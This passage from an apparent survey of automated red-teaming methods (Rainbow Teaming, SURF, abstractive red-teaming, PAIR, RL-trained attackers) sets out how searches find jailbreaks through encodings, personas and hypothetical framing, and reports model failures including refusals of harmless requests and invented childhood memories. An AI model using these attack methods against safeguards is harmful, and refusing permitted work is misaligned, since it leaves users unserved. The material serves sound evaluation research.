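After 2,000 iterations of the search, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the archived prompts for Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B were successful. The rate was 98% for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These rates cover only prompts that the search had selected for success. A system prompt that stressed safety lowered GPT-4's figure for Llama 2-chat 7B to 51%, although Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged 74% of the prompts successful.

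A separate experiment comes closer to measuring a success rate per request. Samvelyan and colleagues took 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, generated one prompt for each behaviour in each of the ten styles, and sent every prompt four times. At least one prompt succeeded for 41 of the 100 behaviours according to Llama Guard, but for only seven according to the benchmark's own classifier. PAIR, which revises prompts for one behaviour at a time, used the same mutator model and generated twice as many prompts, but succeeded on only 11 behaviours according to Llama Guard and one according to the benchmark's classifier. Rainbow Teaming did better by both measures, but its success rate depends heavily on the classifier used.

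An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to find out what that part contributes. Samvelyan and colleagues tried several:

- **Stepping stones.** One version wrote each prompt from scratch, and another mutated prompts only within their own cells. Both had lower success rates than the full method. In a separate test on trivia questions designed to make a model answer wrongly, writing from scratch filled 90% of the cells, compared with 97% when the search reused earlier questions.
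- **The similarity filter.** Without it, the success rate rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike. Self-BLEU, a measure of shared wording, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The filter had discarded about 24% of the mutated prompts.
- **The comparing judge.** One version instead kept whichever prompt got the higher score from Llama Guard. Its success rate rose according to Llama Guard and fell according to GPT-4, which suggests that the search was exploiting quirks of the scorer.

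The filter result is a good reason not to rank searches by success rate alone. Attack styles overlap, so one strong prompt with trivial edits can fill many cells, making the archive look better while it contains fewer distinct attacks. For the assistant, a single flattering poem could fill the cells for letter, verse and play scene if the mutator added "Dear Sir" to one copy and a stage direction to another.

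Human checks supported the automatic judges, though less so in cybersecurity. On 100 pairs of prompts and replies, people judged 70% of the replies unsafe, compared with 66% for GPT-4 and 77% for Llama Guard. In a cybersecurity version of the search, an automatic judge counted every prompt in the archives as successful, but human experts accepted 80% to 94% of them, depending on the model.

### Several prompts per cell

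Rainbow Teaming discards every prompt that loses a comparison, even if it works almost as well as the winner. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) instead lets each cell hold any number of prompts. Its search writes several candidates at once, and a judge model estimates the probability that each reply is unsafe. Every candidate whose reply scores above 0.6 enters the cell. Scoring candidates separately also avoids comparing each new prompt with the growing list of prompts already in the cell.

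Against Ministral-8B, RainbowPlus collected an average of 10,418 prompts, while the archive of its predecessor, Rainbow Teaming, could hold only 100. With one set of starting prompts, 87.39% of RainbowPlus's prompts succeeded, compared with 54.36% when Dang and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming. Their headline success rate of 95.55% for RainbowPlus counts only the highest-scoring prompt in each archive cell.

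It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from the larger cells, because the scoring, the number of candidates and the running time also changed. Against Gemma-2-9b, RainbowPlus ran for 8.4 hours on average and Rainbow Teaming for 1.2, although RainbowPlus was faster on two other models. The two methods had about the same diversity scores on most models, but Dang and colleagues calculated RainbowPlus's score from one prompt per cell, so it doesn't show that the thousands of other prompts differ much.

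In a second test, each request counted once, however many prompts were derived from it. RainbowPlus succeeded on an average of 81.1% of 400 requests across 12 models, most of them open models of about 7 billion parameters. On GPT-4.1 Nano it succeeded on only 6.0%, compared with 20.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo, a method that refines its strategy before the test.

In a format search, it is useful to keep extra prompts in a cell. A single poem that draws praise may do so by chance, but forty differently worded poems that all draw praise give developers a better idea of what to correct.

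### Choosing what counts as a kind

Samvelyan et al. and Dang et al. both name hand-chosen descriptors as a limitation. Later methods offer alternatives, but none of those described below learns a set of format descriptors by itself.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes each prompt by its risk category and attack style, which it calls goal-driven behaviour. Both come from fixed lists much like Rainbow Teaming's. What is new is that the paper uses them to train several specialised attacker models. Each attacker is rewarded for producing the kind of prompt assigned to it, and a MAP-Elites archive supplies varied training examples. The paper reports 27.63% better coverage of its grid than earlier trained attackers, and a 25.97% higher QD-score, a measure that usually adds up the fitness of all filled cells. Its main argument is sound. Prompts can differ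 in wording and still use the same attack, so measures of shared words are a poor substitute for descriptors that matter to the tester.

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) adds personas to RainbowPlus's mutations without making them a third axis of the grid. Each persona is a short biography of the prompt's supposed writer, and the mutator adapts the prompt's tone, vocabulary and circumstances to fit it. The search can use one fixed persona throughout, or generate a new one for a given prompt and keep it if a judge rates it at least as suitable as the current one.

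Averaged over six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, the results were:

| Method | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Fixed historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Generated expert red-teamers | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The fixed historical revisionist persona had the highest success rate, but it was the best of four that Deng and colleagues wrote by hand. Two others, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, did slightly worse than no persona. The generated experts are the better evidence because they raised both figures without anyone selecting the best one afterwards.

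These personas describe who is asking, while the accountant and the park-keeper in the small archive describe who is answering. A model could respond quite differently to the two kinds of persona. Biographies can also alter the request. The historical revisionist, for example, moved requests into earlier eras, which may change the facts a model has to consider.

### Species without a grid

A search can also group prompts by similarity as it runs. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) calls these groups species. The search chooses parents from different species so that one successful species doesn't take over. Researchers don't have to list the kinds of prompt in advance, but they still have to decide how to measure similarity and how to use it to form groups.

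Shelar and Desell compared two measures of similarity between prompts. One used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that tend to be close for texts with similar meanings. The other used a model's estimate of whether each prompt implies the other. They combined each measure with two rules for grouping prompts into species. The first rule adds a prompt to a species if it is close enough to that species' best member. The second links prompts in chains, so if A is close to B and B is close to C, all three can belong to the same species even when A and C have little in common.

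These choices greatly changed how a fixed collection of 3,139 prompts was grouped. With embeddings and chains, the largest species held 14% of the grouped prompts, and 1.7% of prompts were in a species about a different topic. With implication and chains, those figures were 96% and 80.6%.

They then ran each of the four combinations ten times, with 2,000 evaluations per run, against Llama 3.1 8B. The median fitness of the 50 best prompts in a run was 0.80 with either chain-based version, 0.69 and 0.63 with the versions based on a best member, and 0.60 without species. The runs varied so much that these differences between grouping rules could be due to chance. The best prompts became less diverse over time in every version.

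One of the joint winners typically had only two species, while the other had 55. The two-species version found many variants of a few starting prompts, including 34 high-scoring variants on a single topic. The other version's best species covered many more topics. Fitness alone would not have revealed this difference. The number of species can also mislead, because versions with more species did not reliably produce more varied prompts.

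Species are probably a poor fit for format searches unless testers change the similarity measure. An embedding designed to capture meaning should place the prose and verse versions of the chair-rental question close together, so the search might put every format of one request into a single species. A grid with genre and layout as descriptors is cruder but keeps the formats separate.

### Different weak cells in different models

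Mitra's 2026 study comes closer to a format search than Rainbow Teaming does. Its archive has 216 cells, defined by three descriptors with six values each: strategy, encoding (including no encoding) and range of prompt length. Some of the strategies are persuasion tactics, such as claiming authority, but the encodings are formats. The searches filled 36 cells.

The highest-scoring cells differed between models:

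| Model | Highest score | Combinations that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.8 | hypothetical or imitation dialogue in ROT13; hypothetical in Pig Latin |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.8 | direct request in ROT13; imitation dialogue in leetspeak |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.4 | no combination did better than an ambiguous reply |

Leetspeak replaces letters with similar-looking digits, and the imitation dialogue is a single message laid out as a conversation. If these differences are real, a developer shouldn't assume that another company's list of weak formats applies to its own model.

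The evidence is too weak to be confident that they are. Mitra used a single placeholder request and a phrase-matching judge with an error rate of about 12%, and ran only about 900 tests per model (30 generations of 30 prompts). In the 50 replies that Mitra checked by hand, most of the judge's errors were ambiguous replies scored as refusals, and none was a refusal scored as compliance. But even if all 50 replies had been refusals, finding no such errors would be compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, 900 tests could produce about 50 false successes, many more than the handful of cells the comparison is based on. The scoring is also unclear, because the description of the method allows only 0, 0.4 and 1, but the results include 0.8.

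### When every score is the same

Mitra's search made no progress against Claude 3.5 Sonnet because every strategy scored 0.4. A new prompt replaces the one stored in a cell only if it scores higher, so filled cells never changed. The program picks parents by drawing three stored prompts and taking the best, which amounted to picking at random because the scores were all equal. It could still spread its tests over empty cells, but it had no way to identify which prompts were close to working.

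Mitra suggests that Claude is harder for this kind of search to attack because it tends to redirect requests rather than flatly refuse them. That is possible, but a judge that scores replies on a scale with only a few steps would produce the same pattern, because it would miss any small differences in how much ambiguous replies reveal.

The same problem can arise at the top of the scale. In Samvelyan and colleagues' ablation, the version that used Llama Guard scores soon reached the maximum of 1 in many cells and made few changes after that, while the judge that compared replies kept finding improvements. But when two replies are equally bland, this judge may pick a winner arbitrarily, which changes the archive without improving it.

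If suppression works and the assistant gives no unwarranted praise in most formats, nearly every cell scores zero, and the search has little advantage over random sampling until it finds a prompt that still elicits such praise. The developers can help by having the judge score excess warmth in small steps. It might give 0.05 to a neutral letter and 0.15 to one that calls the plan "interesting", and the search could build on the second. The developers should check that such small differences are real, since otherwise the search will only follow noise in the judge's scores.

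### Can a filled archive serve as a map?

Reading a finished archive as a map of where a model is safe and where it isn't requires assumptions that the algorithm does not guarantee, though the grid does look like such a map when coloured by score. Researchers often describe archives as maps. Mouret and Clune wrote that their method maps the entire feature space, and Samvelyan and colleagues present their archive as a diagnostic tool for a model's weaknesses.

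Each cell stores only the best result from all the attempts made in it, so it gives a maximum. A developer who wants to know how often users will meet the behaviour needs a rate. Suppose that 1% of prompts in verse and 1% of prompts for letters draw unwarranted praise. A search that tries 240 prompts in verse and 20 for letters has a 91% chance of finding at least one failure in verse, but only an 18% chance of finding one in letters. The finished grid would probably show verse as a weakness and letters as safe, although the assistant is equally likely to flatter someone in either.

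The number 240 is realistic. Rainbow Teaming usually processed 16 prompts per iteration, so 2,000 iterations produced about 32,000 candidates. The filter removed 24% of them, leaving an average of about 240 for each of the 100 cells. The search deliberately gives more attempts to cells with low scores, so the candidates were not evenly spread. This is sensible if the aim is to find a working prompt for every cell, but it also evens out the final scores, which hides differences in how easy it was to find a working prompt for each cell.

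Samvelyan and colleagues' transfer experiment shows how much the attempts matter. They tested prompts from archives built against one model on other models. Prompts found by searching against Llama 2-chat 7B succeeded on that model 95% of the time, as scored by Llama Guard. Those found by searching against Mistral 7B succeeded on it only 1% of the time, although both sets of archives covered the same 100 cells. A tester who had used only the prompts found against Mistral would have concluded that the Llama model had almost no weaknesses.

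A low score or an empty cell can therefore mean that the target is safe there, that the mutator is bad at writing that kind of prompt, or that the search made few attempts there. High scores are better evidence, provided that the judge was right, because one leak proves that leaks are possible. But stored scores are likely to be too high. The search keeps whichever prompt scored best, so one lucky reply can put a weak prompt in the archive and keep it there.

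To estimate the leak rate in each cell, the developers could write a fixed number of new prompts per cell, without selecting them for success, and record the share that draw praise. With 50 prompts for each of the small archive's nine cells, they would need 450 replies. A cell with a 30% leak rate would produce about 15 leaks, while one with a 1% rate would usually produce none. They should leave the stored prompts out of this count, since the search chose them for their high scores. Sending a stored prompt another 50 times would show how reliably that prompt works, but not how the assistant handles the rest of its cell.

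## Searching over descriptions of prompts instead of wordings

A grid covers only the kinds of prompt its designers thought of, and Rainbow Teaming's ten attack styles include no layouts. Two methods from early 2026 instead take their kinds of prompt from large collections of existing prompts. Both search over attributes, which are plain-language descriptions of one property of a prompt, such as "restricts the answer to yes or no" or "is about cars".

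Murray and colleagues give the example of a true-or-false question about whether sound can travel through a vacuum, with an instruction to reply only yes or no. Two of this prompt's attributes are the restricted answer and the scientific subject, and countless other questions have both.

Best-of-N edits the letters of a prompt, while an attribute search changes the prompt's description and has a language model write a new prompt to match. Two prompts with the same attributes may therefore share few words. In a grid, every prompt needs a value for every descriptor, and each new descriptor multiplies the number of cells. In an attribute search, a prompt can have any small set of attributes. A pool of 1,000 attributes contains more than eight trillion sets of five, far too many for an archive, so the search tracks promising attributes instead of trying to fill every combination.

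This freedom complicates format testing because an attribute such as "is about cars" describes substance, so an attribute search can change the request as well as its format. The assistant's developers would have to make every prompt ask for an opinion on the same modest ideas and let only the format attributes vary.

### How SURF works

Murray and colleagues used a search called SURF to find format-dependent failures. It needs only a model's replies, so it works on commercial models. The tester writes a rubric that describes the unwanted behaviour and when it would be appropriate.

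The attributes come from the prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, even when the target is another company's model. To extract them, Murray and colleagues followed Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), who in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* had a language model write ten sentences about each prompt's content, style, tone and formatting. The search then runs in rounds:

1. Draw up to five attributes at random. In the first round, every attribute in the pool has the same chance.
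2. Have a language model write a prompt that fits all of them. Repeat until there are about 360 prompts.
3. Send each prompt to the target, and have a judge score the reply from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. Pool these prompts with those retained from earlier rounds, and keep only the highest-scoring ones.
5. Give each attribute a new weight, and draw the next round's attributes in proportion to the weights.

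The weight of an attribute a is

w(a) = the sum of the scores of all retained prompts whose attributes include a.

Scores usually stop rising after 5 to 15 rounds. Separate runs converge on different failures, so Murray and colleagues typically ran 15 in parallel. Fifteen runs of ten rounds each use 54,000 prompts.

Suppose the assistant's developers run SURF with a rubric for unwarranted praise, and these four prompts remain after a round:

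| Prompt | Score | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | asks for a record, formal vocabulary, about a business |
| 2 | 80 | asks for a record, formal vocabulary |
| 3 | 40 | asks for verse, about a business |
| 4 | 30 | asks for verse, one-sentence limit |

"Asks for a record" and "formal vocabulary" each get a weight of 90 + 80 = 170. "About a business" gets 90 + 40 = 130, "asks for verse" gets 70, and the one-sentence limit gets 30. The weights add up to 570, so the chances for each draw in the next round are about 30%, 30%, 23%, 12% and 5%. The search will favour formal requests for records, but it may also combine "asks for a record" with "asks for verse", which none of the four prompts did.

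The formula adds scores rather than averaging them, so an attribute found in three prompts that score 40 outweighs one found in a single prompt that scores 90. An attribute found in no retained prompt has a weight of zero. If the formula is taken literally, such an attribute can never return, so each run depends heavily on its first round, which tries at most 1,800 attributes. If one attribute in 10,000 mentioned records, a single run would have at most a 16% chance of trying one, and 15 runs together would have at most a 93% chance. The prompt with that attribute would still have to score well enough to be retained.

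### Results on seven models

Murray and colleagues looked for five behaviours that are often useful but can appear where they don't belong: writing code, analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress, using mathematics, contradicting the user, and refusing. The table gives the share of each search's 75 outputs that violated the rubric.

| Behaviour | Tülu 3 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini |
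|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 97% | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% |
| Cold analysis | 100% | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% |
| Contradiction | 85% | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% |
| Code | 47% | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% |
| Mathematics | 13% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% |

Many of the failures are strange. Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a routine web function, apparently because the request mentioned invoices and vouchers. When a parent wrote that they had accidentally locked their son in his room, Opus 4.5 treated the message as a riddle and solved it.

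As with Rainbow Teaming, these percentages cover only prompts selected for high scores, so 100% for refusals doesn't mean a model often refuses harmless requests. Similarly, 0% doesn't necessarily mean a model never shows the behavior. GPT-5.1 has 0% for code, yet Murray and colleagues print a reply in which it turned a few sentences about what to do in different weather into a Python program.

Mathematics had the lowest rates on most models. Murray and colleagues suggest that either models have learned better when to use mathematics or SURF is worse at finding this failure. The results for Grok and Tülu 3 show that the search can find it in some models, which makes the zeros for the Claude models somewhat more reassuring. Testers could distinguish between the two explanations by training a model to use mathematics in the wrong places and checking whether SURF catches it.

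Murray and colleagues also don't report how many failures the same number of prompts would have produced with attributes drawn at random throughout, so the table doesn't show how much the reweighting contributes.

### Rewording the prompts that worked

To test whether the failures were flukes, Murray and colleagues took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches and reworded each one 20 ways without changing its substance. They sampled 100 replies to every version, for a total of 90,000 replies per search. Except in mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly.

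Such a result must come from something that survives rewording, such as the subject, the layout or the kind of question, rather than from a single lucky reply or one peculiar string of characters. Many best-of-N hits, by contrast, fail to recur even when the tester sends exactly the same text. A failure that survives rewording is more worrying in practice, because users who have never seen the test prompt can run into it with their own words. It is also easier to correct, because developers can write many training examples of the same kind.

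However, the average hides some large differences between similar wordings. Murray and colleagues asked Haiku 4.5 whether 2+5=7 in dozens of ways, 20 times each. It wrongly answered no every time to "Is 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" or "Is two+five=seven?" They found no clear pattern in the syntax or formatting. An attribute such as "asks whether a simple sum is right" fits all four questions, so it helps a search find the failure but doesn't separate the wordings that trigger it from those that don't.

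### Abstractive red-teaming

Rahn and colleagues developed abstractive red-teaming to find failures that honest users will encounter. They argue that fixed test sets are too small to catch rare failures, and that searches that refine a single prompt tend to end with wordings nobody would type. Their method searches for categories of queries. A category is a set of attributes, such as "in Chinese" and "asks about family roles", and it covers every query that fits, so a large deployment will receive queries from even an obscure category.

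A character specification, which is a list of principles for the assistant's conduct, determines what counts as bad. Rahn and colleagues used 12 principles from Claude's constitution, including that the assistant should not be racist and should not imply that it has a life history. To score a category, one model writes 16 queries that fit it and the target answers each query once. A reward model r, trained separately for each principle, then rates how badly each reply violates the principle. The category's score is the mean,

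R = (1/16) × [r(x₁, y₁) + … + r(x₁₆, y₁₆)],

where x is a query and y the reply.

Rahn and colleagues trained the models that write categories and queries on 1.4 million user queries from public datasets, to keep the output close to what people really ask. An optional filter gives the lowest possible score to any query that openly asks for the bad behaviour. The assistant's developers would need a similar filter to exclude requests like "write a glowing letter about my plan".

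They tried two search algorithms. Category-Level RL (CRL) trains the category-writing model with reinforcement learning to produce high-scoring categories more often. It leaves the query-writing model unchanged, which keeps the queries natural. Training on the best of the 16 scores worked better than training on their mean, even though the final evaluation used the mean.

Query-Category Iteration (QCI) involves no further training:

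1. Keep the five highest-scoring queries found so far, with their replies.
2. Ask a strong language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) for five attributes that these queries share.
3. Write 240 new queries: 40 from single attributes, 40 from pairs, and so on up to all five, plus 40 from random categories.
4. Score the replies, add the new queries to the old ones, and return to step 1.

The random categories let QCI bring in new attributes at every step, which SURF's formula cannot do. But like SURF, QCI settles quickly on whatever its first queries turn up, so Rahn and colleagues ran 15 copies in parallel.

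For a baseline, they drew categories at random from the category-writing model. Each method had a budget of 102,400 queries to the target and ran three times. On GPT-4.1 Mini, the best categories had these average scores:

| Principle | Random | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| Abuse | −1.06 | 7.75 | 3.26 |
| Illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| Religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

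Scores are comparable only within a row. The reward model learned from pairs of examples, and if the scores of two replies differ by d, the model's probability that the higher-scoring one is worse is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The gap of 0.8 between CRL and QCI on AI supremacy corresponds to 69%, and the gap of about 9 between either method and random sampling to almost 100%.

Both algorithms beat random sampling in every setting tested. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CRL finished ahead of QCI on 11 of the 12 principles, but QCI improved faster and did better on small budgets. CRL tended to use many attributes, sometimes ten or more, which made its categories narrower and its queries more alike.

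These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because the same reward model guided the search and measured its success. A search can then exploit the scorer's quirks, which *AI Finds A Way* (2026) says happened with an early version of Rainbow Teaming. Rahn and colleagues also left the filter off for this comparison, so a category could score highly if its prompts requested the bad behaviour. In one run on GPT-4.1 Mini, CRL's best category for abuse had prompts that told the assistant to be rude and included Spanish profanity. The results show that the algorithms are good at raising the score, but not how much better than chance they are at finding failures in innocent queries.

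The filtered searches did find such failures, which Rahn and colleagues present as examples. When users asked Claude Sonnet 4 in Chinese for a short, casual essay about the Spring Festival, it often reminisced about its childhood and its mother's preparations. It is hard to say whether this counts as a leak. The request doesn't require a false life history, since a competent writer could describe the festival without inventing a mother. But a chatty essay on a family holiday certainly invites one, and some users would expect the narrator to be fictional.

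Format and subject can also affect responses jointly. In a summary of the work, Rahn and colleagues report that a question about future technology was far more likely to draw claims of AI supremacy when it was in Chinese and asked for a sequential list. They suspect accidental links in the training data are responsible, as Murray and colleagues found in Tülu 3.

### Missing attributes and unfaithful prompts

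An attribute search can't test a format that is missing from its pool, except by accident. If nobody in the source data ever requested a record with a comment field, SURF could run for weeks on the assistant and find no praise. Testers can easily fix this by adding attributes by hand. The small format space described earlier has 1,344 variants, but its options come to only 22 attributes, 16 for the answer and six for the request.

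Some causes are hard to express as attributes. Rahn and colleagues told the model that wrote their attributes to describe only what was present in a query and to avoid very specific words. But the failures in Tülu 3 weakened when any other text came before the prompt, so they were triggered partly by the absence of preceding text. Both papers also work from single messages, which excludes anything that depends on an earlier turn.

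The model that writes the prompts may not follow its instructions. For example, one of Rahn and colleagues' categories describes advertisements that reflect early 20th-century attitudes. None of the three sample queries they print for it fits that description, because one asks for a tweet and the other two ask for advertisements from the 1950s. Some sets of five randomly drawn attributes will even be contradictory, such as those with both "in English" and "in French".

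SURF's weights depend on the attributes given to the prompt-writing model, whether or not they appear in the prompt. If that model ignores "asks for verse" and requests a record instead, and the record contains praise, SURF credits "asks for verse" for the praise. To prevent this, a separate model could label the attributes of each finished prompt, and the search could calculate the weights from those labels. The labels would also cover anything the prompt-writing model added unasked, such as a remark that the user has worked on the plan for years.

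### Separating the cause from its company

Even when every prompt is faithful, a high weight shows only that an attribute was present when the target failed. In the worked example, "asks for a record" and "formal vocabulary" both had a weight of 170 because they occurred in the same two prompts. The formula can't distinguish them, and later rounds may keep sampling them together.

Rahn and colleagues tested some of their categories by ablation. In one category, Russian-speaking users ask for a set number of drawbacks of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in 29.2% of its replies. The researchers then replaced one attribute at a time with each of five alternatives, for example Russian with Polish or Paris with Rome. Every replacement lowered the rate, so each attribute contributed to it.

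They removed attributes from the Spring Festival category one at a time, each time dropping the one whose loss mattered least. They dropped conciseness first, then the word count, the Chinese language and the casual style, until only the festival was left. The rate of invented family history fell as they did so. The ranking is somewhat uncertain, because deleting an attribute from a description doesn't delete it from the prompts. A model asked to write a query about the Spring Festival, with no language specified, may well write it in Chinese anyway. Replacing "in Chinese" with "in English" would be a cleaner test.

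For the assistant, the developers could settle the tie with 100 modest ideas and four versions of each request, combining either layout with either vocabulary. The ideas must be the same in all four versions, and someone should check that the formal versions really are formal and that nothing else has changed. The judge should not know which hypothesis the developers favour. Suppose these are the numbers of replies with unwarranted praise, out of 100 in each case:

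| | Formal vocabulary | Plain vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Record | 31 | 33 |
| Prose | 2 | 1 |

Asking for a record adds 29 cases of praise when the vocabulary is formal and 32 when it is plain. Changing the vocabulary changes the count by at most two in either layout, which could easily be chance. Formal vocabulary had only occurred alongside requests for records, which were the cause of the praise. If praise had been common only in formal requests for records, the developers would have concluded that both attributes were needed to produce it.

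The description "record" may be too broad to identify the cause of the praise. The prompts that asked for a record also asked for a comment field, which gives the assistant somewhere to put a compliment. The developers could repeat the test with records that have only numerical fields, and with prose assessments that end in a line headed "Comment". If the praise depends on the comment rather than the layout, corrective examples made only of records would miss part of the problem.

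## Attacker models that learn from the target's replies

SURF stores what it has learned as a list of weights and never changes the language model that writes its prompts, whereas CRL trains the model that writes its categories. An attacker model can also do all of the learning itself, without an archive or a pool of attributes. A prompted attacker reads the target's replies and revises its next prompt, but its model weights stay the same. A trained attacker writes many prompts, and reinforcement learning then makes the successful kinds more probable. In co-training, the target, which papers usually call the defender, also learns from the prompts that succeeded against it.

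### Revising within a conversation

The best-known prompted attacker is PAIR, which Chao and colleagues published in 2023. Its memory is the text of the conversation so far, which it normally loses when it moves on to the next request.

Such an attacker might begin by sending the assistant a plain question and get a dry assessment. It might then request a letter and, if the letter calls the plan "interesting", request a record with a comment field, guessing that room for a personal remark would bring out more. But if every reply is equally dry, the attacker has only its general knowledge of language models to guide its next choice of format. It could also just as easily change the content of the request, for example by adding that the user has worked on the plan for ten years.

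*AutoPI* leaves less to the attacker's judgement. Its attacker writes one attack for each of 132 sub-techniques in a published taxonomy, then uses feedback from a judge to rework the ones that fail. A format search could work through a list of genres and layouts in the same way.

An attacker model can write its attacks independently, which is simpler and lets them run in parallel, or it can write them in sequence and see the results of each before writing the next. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, compared the two approaches. The attacker was a prompted model with frozen weights, and an attack succeeded if it made the target break an instruction from a higher authority, such as the developer. For the same number of queries, the sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of queries.

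*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, reporting that a single pass can beat repeated revision with the same amount of compute. Its attacker writes 1,000 prompts for each harmful request in one pass, without receiving any replies. Two small open models then answer every prompt five times each, a judge scores the answers, and only the 30 best prompts go to the real target. At least one of the 30 succeeded for 99.5% of 200 requests on GPT-4o and 96.0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper lists 39.0% and 3.0% for PAIR.

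The two results probably differ because the studies counted different things. Wallace and colleagues counted queries to the target. Jailbreak-Zero sends the target very few queries, but it first collects 10,000 replies per request from the stand-in models. A sequential attacker also processes a longer conversation at each step, so its later attempts take more computation. An outside tester with limited access to a model would therefore gain more from revision. The assistant's developers can query their own model as often as they like, so many independent attempts may suit them better.

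### Learning across requests

A trained attacker keeps no record of individual prompts. Its memory is the change in its weights, which carries over from one request to the next. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, uses a common training method called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO):

1. The attacker writes 16 prompts for each of 96 harmful requests.
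2. The target answers them, and a judge gives each prompt a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
3. The program calculates each prompt's advantage, A = (r − r̄)/σ, where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards for that request.
4. An update makes the tokens of prompts with a positive advantage more probable and those of prompts with a negative advantage less probable.

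Suppose an attacker writes 16 prompts about the chair-rental plan. Only two ask for a record, and only those two draw praise. Their advantage is about +2.6, and the advantage of the other 14 is about −0.4. After the update, the attacker will ask for records more often, probably for the toast café as well as for the chairs. It draws each prompt at random from its current habits, and training shifts those habits, so the format changes without the attacker deciding to change it.

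If all 16 prompts fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that request. This will usually happen when a suppression works in most formats. Suppose the assistant flatters users one time in three when it writes a one-page French record in verse with the park-keeper as speaker, but never in any other form. Suppose also that the attacker begins by choosing evenly among the 1,344 variants in the small format space. Eight of those variants, one for each form of request, ask for that form of answer, so each prompt has a 1 in 504 chance of success and about 3% of groups contain a success. An update with 96 requests would have about three such groups, or 48 usable prompts. Tava's program skips any update with fewer than 64 usable prompts, so it would skip about two out of three updates.

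By contrast, if the assistant flattered users in a third of all records, three groups in four would contain a success and the attacker would learn quickly. Reinforcement learning is therefore much better at exploiting a leak it has already found by chance than at finding a rare one. Graded scores that give some credit for slight warmth would help it find rare leaks, as they would in an archive search.

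Tava's experiment is also an example of co-training. After every two attacker updates, the defender trains on pairs of replies, with a harmful answer that an attack drew out and a short refusal that the defender should prefer. It also trains on pairs meant to keep it answering harmless requests. If the assistant learned in the same way, it would soon stop flattering people in records, and a prompt that asked for verse might then earn the attacker a higher reward than another request for a record. A defender whose weights keep changing makes it hard to tell whether the attacker is improving, so Tava measures the attacker's progress against a frozen copy of the original defender.

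### Why rewarding success alone narrows the search

In GRPO with this reward, a prompt scores the same no matter how many similar prompts the attacker has already tried. Suppose an attacker asks for records, letters and verse equally often, and these draw unwarranted praise 30%, 20% and 20% of the time. In a simplified model of training, each update multiplies a format's share of the prompts by its success rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. After five updates, 79% of the prompts ask for a record, and after ten, 97% do. By then the attacker has almost stopped asking for letters and verse, though each still works 20% of the time. This loss of variety is easy to miss because the success rate per prompt has risen from 23% to almost 30%.

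Perez and colleagues' question-writing model, which came to put the word "invisible" in most of its questions, was an early case. *AutoPI* cites a more recent comparison from a red-teaming system called ASPIRE. A search that only exploited known successes had a higher attack success rate than one that only explored (45.5% against 40.0%), but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81).

Tava measured the narrowing during training. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the defender was Phi-4-mini-instruct, and the reward was success alone. In each of three runs, the attacker received 24 updates and the defender 12. After every attacker update, the attacker wrote eight prompts for each of 26 requests that were not in its training set. Tava then calculated what he calls Attack Diversity Retention (ADR):

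ADR = (sum of d over all requests, after training) / (sum of d over the same requests, before training).

Here d is the average cosine distance between the embeddings of all pairs of valid prompts for one request. Cosine distance is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. An ADR of 1 means the trained attacker's prompts for a request are as spread out as the untrained attacker's, and 0.75 means they are a quarter less spread out. Because d compares only prompts for the same request, repetitive prompts give a low d even if the requests cover many subjects.

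| Final check | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| ADR, comparing prompts of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First prompt succeeds, untrained attacker | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First prompt succeeds, trained attacker | 85% | 58% | 77% |

The attacker lost well over a third of its diversity while becoming far more successful. The ADR rose at first, to 1.41 after one update in one run and to 1.66 after two updates in another, then fell in both. A developer who checked diversity only at the start of training would have missed the decline.

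Tava also sorted the successful attacks into seven families. One of these, format transformation, is close to what a format search tests, because it covers requests for the content in another form, such as a list, a translation or code. It accounted for 13 of the untrained attacker's 20 successes (65%), but only 16% of the successes in the last three updates. Hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment, rose from 0% to 63% of successes.

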